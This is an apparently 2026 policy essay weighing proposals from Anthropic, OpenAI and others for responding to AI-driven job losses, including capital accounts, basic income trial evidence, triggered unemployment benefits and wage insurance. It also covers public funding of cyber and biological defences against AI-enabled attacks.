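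Larger deposits would help, but they would be very expensive. An account needs $300,000 to provide $12,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. With returns of 5%, the government would have to deposit about $69,400 per account 30 years in advance, or $235,000 five years in advance. For 200 million working-age adults, the 30-year option would cost almost $14 trillion, about what Sanders's office estimates all the large AI businesses are worth.

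Withdrawals for retraining would slow the growth further. At a 5% return, a worker who took out $1,000 for a course would have $4,322 less after 30 years. That may be worthwhile if the course leads to a job, but not if AI then automates that job.

Donors can already put AI shares into the children's accounts. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Temporary Regulations On Trump Accounts And Contributions* explains that, as an exception to the index-fund rule, governments and charities may give publicly traded American shares to a whole class of at least 5,000 children. The accounts generally must keep the shares for five years or until the year the child turns 18, whichever comes first. Musk's promised SpaceX shares could stay in the accounts for years under this exception. They could also reach children whose parents haven't yet claimed an account, though Musk hasn't said how he will give them.

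Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Tom Brown, one of its founders, plans to donate to the accounts, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids*. These gifts may help children, but Congress would have to change the law before the accounts could cover adults.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

Cash has been tested far more than universal capital. In the OpenResearch trial, which Altman helped to fund, two non-profit organisations chose 1,000 low-income people at random and gave each $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. The participants lived in Texas and Illinois and were 21 to 40 when they joined. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

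*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups using surveys, employers' records and diaries that participants kept on their phones. Labour force participation was 4.1 percentage points lower among those who received $1,000, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. For every dollar the programme paid, the household earned about 28 cents less from other sources.

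People used most of the extra time for leisure. The payments did not lead to better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues found no significant overall effect on education. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

These results weaken the case that cash helps people find better work, at least within three years. Most of the payment still added to what families could spend, so the results do not show that people stop working when they receive money. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the payments were worth nearly as much to recipients as they cost the government, including lost tax revenue.

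The trial also supports Trammell and Ho's worry about saving. Recipients used nearly all the money to consume more or work less, although they knew the payments would end. If people with low incomes treat a permanent basic income the same way, few will use it to build up capital.

Other American trials have given more favourable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the thirty that assigned money at random and published employment results, the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the thirty gave money to at least 500 people. The OpenResearch trial's size and use of employers' records make it stronger evidence than a typical small pilot.

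### A dividend for a whole state

A trial that pays a thousand people across two states cannot show what happens when everyone gets money. Alaska's yearly dividend comes closer because almost every Alaskan receives it. That leaves no comparison group within the state, so *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the payments began in 1982.

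The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, and others who would not have worked at all may have taken part-time jobs.

Based on studies of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu would have expected Alaska's dividend to reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points, but their main estimate was a rise of 0.1 points. They think the dividend also created jobs, because Alaskans spent it in local shops and restaurants. Earlier research suggests that this spending would add about 1.0 point, still leaving an expected fall of 0.7. The pattern across industries offers some support for their explanation, because any loss of employment appears in businesses that sell outside the state and not in those that serve local customers.

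The dividend may also be too small to make many people quit. An average family received about $3,900 a year, whereas OpenResearch paid each participant $12,000. Alaska pays its dividend from investments, but a basic income funded by taxes would leave taxpayers with less to spend, so it would probably create fewer jobs.

### When there is no job to leave

Both studies took place in economies where most people could find work, and they mainly measured how many chose to work less. That would matter little if employers no longer needed people, because the economy loses nothing when someone nobody would hire stays at home. Mass automation would therefore weaken the most common objection to a basic income, that it discourages work.

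It would also make the studies a poor guide to how well a basic income would work. OpenResearch's recipients generally had other income and could look for a job when the payments ended. A family of four with no wages would have to live on $24,000 a year, well below the official American poverty line. Paying $1,000 a month to every adult would still cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly nine times the yearly payout that Sanders's office expects from its fund.

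The job growth that Jones and Marinescu see in Alaska might also disappear in a highly automated economy. When Alaskans spent their dividends, restaurants needed more cooks and waiters. Automated restaurants might buy more machines instead, and the money would go to the machines' owners. A short trial also cannot show whether a government would keep paying people for decades after it stopped needing their work.

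### Services that don't depend on share prices

Many people on the left would rather guarantee homes, health care and transport than pay a dividend that depends on the stock market. A family needs as much medicine after a crash as before it, and may need more if someone loses a job because of it. Families who live on dividends also have a reason to oppose wage increases that would reduce their payments.

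Anna Coote and Andrew Percy, two British advocates of universal basic services, argue that people can meet some needs better collectively than by buying services individually. Health care is the clearest example. If treatment costs an average of $5,000 per person a year, a $5,000 payment is more than a healthy person needs and far too little for someone with a $200,000 cancer bill, whereas a public health service can cover the care each of them needs.

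Cash also works badly when there isn't enough of something to buy. Suppose 100 families want to live in a town with 90 homes. If each family receives another $1,000 a month, they can bid up the rents, but ten families will still have no home there. A government could solve the problem by building ten more homes. Public services relieve a shortage only if they add to the supply, however, and the government could build the homes and pay cash as well.

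Neither cash nor free services require families to follow the stock market, but services give people less choice. The couple in the table could use cash to move closer to a sick parent, while a free flat might keep them in one town. A single public provider may also have little reason to improve. Services therefore make the most sense where needs vary unpredictably or the market cannot supply enough, and cash is better for food, clothes and most other things.

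### What people get from work besides pay

People who lose their jobs may miss working even if payments replace all of their income. Anthropic writes that there is dignity in work, but also that people are more than their jobs and that AI may eventually lead to a society in which they work far less.

*New Research*, a list of papers by Sarah Miller, one of the economists on the OpenResearch trial, describes some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and society. But most of them had chosen how much to work, which is very different from being unable to find a job.

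Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, but they no longer had to think of themselves as unemployed. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects. That part might fade if hardly anyone worked, but people could still miss the company of colleagues and the feeling of being useful.

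If unemployment exceeds any historical peak, Anthropic wants governments to spend much more on jobs serving people and communities, where the United States already has persistent staff shortages. Schools and health services would get more workers, and people who wanted paid jobs could still find some. Anthropic acknowledges that the aim of providing paid jobs rests on a value judgment, but says the case for the spending doesn't depend on it. That is true as long as patients and pupils benefit from having a person there. If machines eventually did the work better, the jobs would exist mainly to benefit the workers, who would probably be aware of this.

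## Income support that grows with job losses

A basic income for every adult would cost trillions of dollars a year, and nobody knows yet whether people will need one. Governments could instead write the rules for extra support now and increase it only if job losses rise. An automatic trigger starts or enlarges a benefit, without a new vote, when a published statistic passes a set level.

The main argument for triggers is that legislatures act slowly and unreliably in an emergency. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, note that Congress let an emergency unemployment benefit programme lapse five times during the Great Recession. Another lapse in December 2020 lasted only days, but about 185,000 Californians who ran out of benefits could not claim again until March 2021.

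### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic uses the national unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, eventually for every working-age adult | Wage insurance, training grants, better job matching, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for companies that retrain staff and keep them |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, extended automatically and equally in every state | Help for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who cannot find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
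| Above any historical peak | Long-term income support | Larger and longer wage insurance, new taxes and ways to share the revenue, more public spending on jobs serving people |

Anthropic doesn't put a number on the highest tier. The official monthly US unemployment rate, first recorded in 1948, peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, while economists usually put the peak during the Great Depression at about 25%. The difference between those rates is more than 17 million people in today's labour force, so a law would have to define the tier more precisely.

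Unemployment insurance normally pays people in proportion to their old wages. In the highest tier, Anthropic proposes gradually moving everyone towards the same basic amount, because it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier after both have been out of work for years. Borrowing could pay for support during a short slump, but support during lasting job losses would need a lasting source of revenue. If those losses came with high inflation or a fiscal crisis, Anthropic proposes turning to measures that need no new spending, such as requiring private insurance.

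A tax credit for keeping staff shows why Anthropic expects to phase out some early measures if job losses become permanent. Suppose a company gets the credit for keeping a bookkeeper whose work AI can do. If she moves into a useful new role within a year or two, the credit has kept her from being unemployed in the meantime. But if demand for human work never recovers, the public pays indefinitely for a job that no longer needs doing, and people who have already lost their jobs get nothing from the credit. Anthropic would still enlarge wage insurance in the highest tier, even though only people who find another job can claim it.

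In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the study of Alaska's dividend, separates the two problems more clearly. She proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give displaced workers longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Everyone would also receive a small "Digital Dividend", which could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Because the dividend would already exist, governments would not have to build a new payment system during a crisis.

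OpenAI's "adaptive safety nets" also rely on triggers. OpenAI proposes first making sure that existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, could cope with a surge in claims. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* reports that extra cash, training vouchers or wage insurance would follow when indicators of disruption passed "pre-defined thresholds". These indicators could include job losses in a single region or industry, which a national average might hide.

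The extra support would phase out when conditions stabilised, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). But unemployment can stabilise at a level as high as 10%, and an American programme already has trouble when that happens.

### How a trigger can switch off too soon

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under the Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, people who have used up those weeks can claim more when unemployment in their state is high. One test, which states may choose to adopt, uses the average unemployment rate over three months. The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016) sets out the rule, which amounts to this:

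**Extra weeks are available if u₀ ≥ 6.5% and u₀ ≥ 1.1 × the lower of u₁ and u₂**

Here u₀ is the current three-month average, and u₁ and u₂ are the averages for the same months one and two years earlier. The comparison with earlier years is called the look-back. A state that passes both parts of the test pays 13 extra weeks of benefits, or 20 if u₀ is at least 8%. In December 2020 California's average was 9.4%, which was 241% of the average a year earlier and 224% of the average two years earlier (Department of Labor, *Trigger Notice No. 2020*, 2020), so Californians could claim 20 extra weeks.

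Now suppose AI pushes a state's unemployment rate from 4% to 10%, and it stays there.

| Year | Unemployment | Compared with one year earlier | Compared with two years earlier | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 250% | 250% | 20 |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 250% | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The extra weeks disappear in year 4, although just as many people are out of work. The state would get them back only if unemployment reached 11%. The programme's designers included the look-back because they wanted to pay only when unemployment was both high and rising. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, which in this example would postpone the cut-off to year 5.

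Every state must also use a test based on the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by the system who are claiming regular benefits. This test requires a rate of at least 5% and has its own look-back, though by 2021 most states had added a 6% test without one. The insured rate leaves out people who have moved on to extended benefits, so it falls as unemployment lasts longer and more people make that move, even if nobody finds a job.

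Minnesota stopped paying Extended Benefits in December 2020, when its insured unemployment rate was 4.80%. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41%, and rising, if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans received the benefits in the final week they were paid. Between the autumn of 2020 and April 2021, the same omission ended Extended Benefits in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving them.

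Anthropic wants to reform these triggers so that extensions are automatic and uniform. But a uniform rule with a look-back would end extended benefits across the whole country at once if high unemployment persisted. A better rule would continue benefits as long as unemployment stayed above the threshold. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* adds a useful safeguard by ending a tier of benefits only if the share of prime-age adults with a job has also risen.

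### What the unemployment rate hides

Officials count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If a town has 1,000 people in the labour force and 50 of them are unemployed, its unemployment rate is 5%. If another 50 lose their jobs to AI, the rate rises to 10%. If 50 people then give up looking, the rate drops to 5.3%, although nobody has found work.

The unemployment rate can also stay low when many people lose their jobs at different times. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace more than 9% of American workers over ten years, according to Windfall Trust. If 0.9% lost their jobs each year and took six months to find new ones, unemployment would be about half a percentage point higher at any time. About 15 million people would have lost a job over the decade, but Anthropic's second tier would never begin.

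Young people who cannot find a first job may not appear in the figures either, for example if they stay at university or stop looking for work. OpenAI (2025) has warned that entry-level work could disappear faster than new jobs are created, leaving many graduates with no way to start a career. Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and labour force participation may be better signals of disruption than unemployment. Anthropic would also watch underemployment, wages and the labour share.

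| Statistic | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job | People who have stopped looking for work | It leaves out most new graduates |
| Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI | Missing entry-level jobs | Hiring also slows when interest rates rise |
| Number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs | Full-time jobs turning into part-time ones | It rises in ordinary recessions too |
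| Average wages | Falling pay among people who keep their jobs | The average goes up if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs |
| Labour share | Income moving from workers to owners | It arrives late, and statisticians revise it |

No single statistic would catch everything, so a law could let any one of several trigger modest support. The type of help should also depend on which statistic triggers it. Longer unemployment benefits, for example, do nothing for a graduate who has never had a job or an accountant who has kept her job at lower pay.

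### What past programmes achieved

The evidence is strongest for longer unemployment insurance. Anthropic cites *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019), in which Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared states during the Great Recession. Some states offered more weeks of benefits than others only because early estimates had overstated their unemployment. The economists concluded that extending benefits, eventually to as long as 99 weeks, raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Other economists, who compared neighbouring counties across state borders, estimated a much larger effect.

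In 2020 Congress also added $600 a week to each claim, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. Peter Ganong and colleagues found that the money greatly increased spending and only slightly slowed the return to work. But many recipients expected their old employers to call them back, and people who lose their jobs to AI would have no such prospect.

Wage insurance helps people who find new jobs at lower pay. A federal programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk who went from $48,000 to $36,000 would receive $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, compared workers just over 50 with those just under 50. Eligible workers returned to work faster, and the programme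 paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts.

A more generous Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered randomly chosen workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they took a full-time job within 26 weeks, but it had little effect on how quickly they found one. A German scheme for older workers attracted few claims. The American result therefore may not apply to younger workers, and no wage supplement can help where employers aren't hiring.

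General government retraining has a mixed record, but courses designed with employers in a particular industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), found earnings gains of about 12% to 34% in randomised trials. These programmes screened applicants, so the same courses might do less for the people they would have rejected. They also trained people for jobs where workers were in short supply, and AI could end the shortage before a trainee graduates.

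Companies could do more of the training themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal from the think tank American Compass to pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. It also cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who objects that companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face many restrictions on deducting the cost of training staff.

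Paying companies to keep their workers can be very expensive. The Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small businesses during the pandemic and forgave most of the loans, largely on condition that the businesses kept paying staff. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the program cost between about $170,000 and $257,000 for each year of employment it saved, because most of the money went to businesses that would have kept their workers anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that retention credits can attract fraud and prop up unproductive companies. Windfall Trust adds that they favour people who already have jobs, although the early harm may fall on people looking for work.

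### Collecting the data and paying people on time

The $600 payment was flat partly because many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. States also took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic therefore wants states to modernise their systems before the next shock, so that they can change benefits quickly, verify identities and check for claims in several states at once.

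It also proposes more money for statistical agencies, new surveys of AI use, and a requirement that AI laboratories and other companies report how they use AI and how it affects their workforce. A small government unit would track AI's spread through each industry, test whether benefit systems could withstand a shock, and identify early warning signs. The unit would be modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created to help manage the economy after the Second World War.

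Early statistics will still sometimes be wrong, as the large revision to the 2025 job figures showed, but waiting for better data would delay help for laid-off workers. The study by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues is reassuring because the accidental extensions it examined were false alarms and did little harm to employment.

A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute may help settle which signals should trigger which policies. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the commission will describe low, moderate and high levels of disruption and link the signs of each to a set of policies. OpenAI is funding it as one of 14 projects that share $1 million in cash, and expects results in 2027.

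### Deciding who lost a job to AI

Some proposals would reserve help for people displaced by AI, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme, helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning propose an AI version, described in a 2025 Anthropic paper, that might begin at about $700 million a year. If unemployment rose from 4.3% to 10%, roughly 9.7 million more Americans would be out of work, and that initial budget would come to about $72 a year for each of them. Mittal and Manning would let the budget grow as more workers were displaced.

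Anyone running such a programme would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. If a company cuts jobs after buying AI software and losing a major customer in the same month, either may be the cause. When an employer stops recruiting, there is no record of who would have been hired. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes subsidies for particular groups because nobody knows whom AI will hurt. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever.

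In another project funded by OpenAI, the Progressive Policy Institute is designing "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changed. If employment among insurance clerks fell by a fifth, for instance, a laid-off clerk could claim without proving why her own employer had let her go. The insurance would probably pay some people who would have lost their jobs anyway, but that is worth accepting to avoid millions of disputes about why people were laid off.

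### Fewer hours, or slower job losses

Companies could also use AI to shorten the working week. OpenAI wants governments to encourage employers and unions to test a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay", as quoted by NDTV, while keeping output and service levels constant. Workers would then keep the time saved as a permanently shorter week or as paid leave.

Workers who get 25% more done per hour can produce in 32 hours what used to take 40. If AI makes that possible at a company with 100 employees and steady sales, the company can give everyone a day off each week or dismiss 20 people. Dismissals would cut its wage bill by a fifth, which is why OpenAI proposes incentives for shorter weeks.

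Labor Notes' *Labor’s Answer to A.I.?* reports that 97% of employers in earlier North American trials kept the shorter week. But those employers had generally volunteered, presumably because they expected it to suit them. Interest in such trials has fallen since 2023, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), although almost 11% of British workers say they work a four-day week. A shorter week fails when AI can do the whole job, because no hours are left to share.

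If unemployment approached 10%, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to slow down how quickly companies displace workers. These measures would have to apply to every firm, because a company that held back alone would lose business to its rivals. Anthropic's justification resembles the one for a robot tax, which is that governments may be unable to compensate the people who lose out.

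Slowing job losses from AI also delays the economic gains. Suppose AI will eventually raise American output by 2% and displace 10 million workers, and a rule spreads the change evenly over ten years instead of five. The country gives up about 5% of one year's output, or $1.5 trillion, which is $150,000 for each displaced worker. If each displaced worker takes a year to find a new job, one million people are unemployed at a time instead of two million, but this lasts twice as long, so the total time out of work is the same.

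Slowing down therefore helps only if it changes what happens to workers, for example by letting more of them retire before their jobs disappear, or find work faster because fewer people are competing for it. If the government could collect the $1.5 trillion and give it to the displaced workers, they would almost certainly prefer the money to a delay, so the case for delay depends on doubting that the government would do this.

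A limit on layoffs would also not cover new companies that displace workers they never employed. An accounting firm that had to keep its bookkeepers could lose its clients to a start-up that has no bookkeepers, and the bookkeepers would lose their jobs when the firm closed.

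## Funding defences against AI-enabled harm

Societal resilience means defences that limit the harm from an attack even when the AI behind it comes from a developer that no regulator can reach. If extortionists lock a hospital's records, the hospital needs these defences, and income support would not help it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares managing AI risks with climate policy. A government can cut emissions, or it can prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Testing a model or delaying its release is like cutting emissions, because it changes what AI can do or who can use it. Adaptation means reducing the damage from a capability, assuming it will spread. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work.

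Others use "resilience" more broadly. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, runs a resilience programme under the company's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* includes model safety and AI's effects on young people in the term. A grant for "AI resilience" may therefore fund work unrelated to disease or hacking.

### Three chances to limit an attack

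Bernardi and colleagues identify three points at which society can still intervene after a dangerous capability has spread. It can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or riskier to attempt, defend against the attempts that still occur, and remedy the damage when an attempt succeeds. They apply this framework to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and it also applies to an engineered virus.

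| | Attack on a hospital's computers | Release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Countries cooperate to find and prosecute attackers | DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders, and laboratories vet their staff |
| Defend | AI tools find and repair flaws before attackers use them | Clean indoor air stops people near the release from catching it |
| Remedy | Staff switch to backup systems and restore the records from copies | Early detection, respirators, vaccines and antivirals keep the outbreak small |

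If three layers each independently stopped half of the harm that reached them, only an eighth would get through. Real layers are less independent. For example, an attacker skilled enough to get past a DNA supplier's checks may also be able to choose a virus that existing vaccines don't cover.

The last layer is also much harder to provide against a virus. The cyberattack is over once the hospital has restored its records and closed the gap, but a virus keeps spreading with no further effort from the attacker and, as Anthropic points out, can evolve to evade countermeasures.

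### Why pay before the danger arrives

The argument for early funding starts from the claim that dangerous capabilities spread, because training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. If costs kept falling at the rate implied by Mosaic's claim, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years.

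Capabilities can also spread without anyone training a new model. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers. Users can bypass a model's safeguards with prompts, and anyone who has the model's parameters can often remove the safeguards cheaply. OpenAI thinks the most advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

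This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a computer, whereas someone who downloads a model that can answer questions about virology still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, though the model can make these easier to acquire.

The next premise is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the lag had been between 5 and 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch put the average at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Both estimates predate the models released in 2026, and neither measures hacking or biological skill directly. The lag could grow if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing them. Defenders may have more time than these figures suggest when a company gives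 a new model to selected partners before releasing it.

Finally, the argument depends on defences taking years to build, which is true of only some. Replacing the ventilation in a country's schools, or the old control equipment in its waterworks, would take far longer than 22 months. But a software company can write a patch in days, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, although they relied on decades of earlier research. Slow projects need money before the dangerous capability exists. For software repair, early funding matters less than whether defenders can use the best models during the lag.

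Governments have good reason to fund biological defences early, whether or not AI-enabled attacks occur, because natural pandemics will come anyway. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If there were a 1% chance each year of another pandemic that bad, the expected loss would be $160 billion a year. Defences that cut this loss by a tenth would be worth $16 billion a year, before counting any risk added by AI.

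### Defences against a virus

Biologists can order custom DNA from suppliers or make it on a benchtop machine. Anthropic wants governments to require suppliers and machine makers to screen each request for hazardous sequences and verify the identity of anyone who asks for one. Screening would make a biological attack harder to start, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. American rules issued in 2024 covered only buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

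If someone releases a virus anyway, health officials need to notice it quickly. Most tests look for a particular virus and miss one that nobody has seen before. "Pathogen-agnostic" surveillance reads all the genetic material in a sample, of sewage for example, and searches for anything unfamiliar or growing fast. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier means only an eighth as many people have caught the virus when the response begins. The United States has a national sewage-testing network, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting its funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

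During a pandemic, power stations, hospitals and food suppliers would have to keep running while scientists developed a vaccine. Anthropic proposes stockpiling respirators, especially reusable ones, for essential workers. At an assumed price of $30 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and spare filters.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove viruses from indoor air. If each infected person would normally infect two others and cleaner air prevented 30% of those infections, each would infect 1.4 others on average. One original case would then lead to 29 new infections in the tenth round instead of 1,024. The 30% is an assumption. Engineers can measure how well a filter cleans a room, but they know much less about how many infections clean air would prevent across a city.

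Anthropic also wants more research on antivirals that work against many viruses, and wants factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. AI may speed up the design of these drugs and vaccines. OpenAI offers vetted developers and American government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). But whatever the model helps to design still needs testing and manufacturing. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus.

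### Repairing software and hardening infrastructure

Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on open-source software, some of it maintained by a few volunteers. Anthropic wants governments to fund its upkeep and help move it to programming languages that prevent common memory errors. "The Great Refactor", a 2025 plan from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes spending $100 million on using AI to convert 100 million lines of code to Rust, one such language, by 2030. At $1 a line, this would be cheap if it worked, though someone would have to check that the new code did the same job as the old.

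A software patch protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old version, identify the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

AI could make this problem much larger. Anthropic wants national cybersecurity agencies to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as they do now, and to process each in under seven days. Researchers published about 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2024, so the agencies would have to prepare for between 400,000 and 4 million a year. A small water utility could not read that many reports, so Anthropic also proposes sending engineers to utilities, school districts and regional hospitals, and setting up security centres that several of them can share.

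Much of this work would be basic, such as listing the equipment an operator owns and installing patches promptly. Operators could also fit one-way data links, which let a pump send its readings without accepting commands from the internet. If a machine is too old to update, Anthropic wants governments to pay operators to isolate it and eventually replace it.

Recovery can be slow if an attack destroys equipment, because some parts take months to make. Anthropic proposes a national reserve of devices that control power grids and water systems. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that cities rehearse restarting the grid.

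Responders also need to know what is happening elsewhere. AI companies can often see attackers misusing their models but may fear lawsuits if they share the evidence with competitors, so Anthropic asks for legal protection for companies that share it. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for the UK government to collect reports of AI incidents. Sharing information across borders is even harder, and one of the 14 policy projects that OpenAI is funding, led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will examine whether countries can legally exchange sensitive information about AI and biological risks.

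### What governments are spending

Anthropic doesn't estimate what its list would cost, and the public grants aimed specifically at AI resilience are small. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies AI risks, announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on. The institute also runs a Challenge Fund for research on misuse and the protection of critical systems, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

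The first round of the Alignment Project, an international fund supported by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to research on making AI systems behave as intended. This research aims to prevent harm at its source rather than help society adapt to it. Britain spends far more on resilience than its AI-labelled grants suggest. In 2023 the government estimated that it spent around £1.5 billion a year on biological security.

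The American government has been shrinking its main civilian agency for cyber defence, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut the agency further. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* puts the reduction at $707 million, while MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts* reports $385 million and the loss of about 867 posts. The two figures may use different baselines.

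The White House says cuts to CISA would return the agency to defending federal networks and working with infrastructure operators, and accuses it of having taken part in censorship, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, objects that the cuts would hurt the programmes that warn utilities and states about threats. She told a Senate hearing in November that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent staff to brief the operators.

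By then the administration was also hiring. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. Federal agencies must also now fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, told the senators that more money does not necessarily bring more security. Agencies can indeed spend it badly, but CISA can't brief a waterworks without staff. New recruits will also need time to replace the experience the agency lost.

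### Who should pay

A water company that neglects its security pays for its own repairs after an attack, but not for the harm caused when schools and dialysis clinics close because they have no water. It therefore has too little reason to spend on security. Disease surveillance has a similar problem, since it protects people whether or not they have paid for it. Both problems are good reasons for public funding or legal requirements, but they don't settle whether the money should come from taxpayers in general or from AI companies.

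Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, accuses OpenAI of shifting its costs to the public in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026). He argues that the company's April paper makes developers responsible for testing models before release but leaves the public to deal with much of what happens afterwards. He also doubts OpenAI's sincerity, because in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that called for audits and incident reports like those the paper now recommends. He adds that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of superintelligence but gave it only 1–2%.

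That history is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's promises, but the public would still need many of these defences if OpenAI closed. Altman has said that no company can deal with the new threats alone, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. He is right about carrying out the work, since an AI company can't run a national disease surveillance system, but that doesn't mean taxpayers should cover the whole bill. A levy on AI companies could pay for protection against the added risk from AI, while general taxes paid for protection against natural epidemics and ordinary crime. However, the levy would collect little from a developer that gives its models away or operates abroad.

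OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber tools, which the company wants defenders to use up within six months. The programme prioritises water utilities, grid operators and local governments in the United States, along with other organisations that have little money for security. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had joined more than 100 companies in warning that time was running short to strengthen cyber defences, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported.

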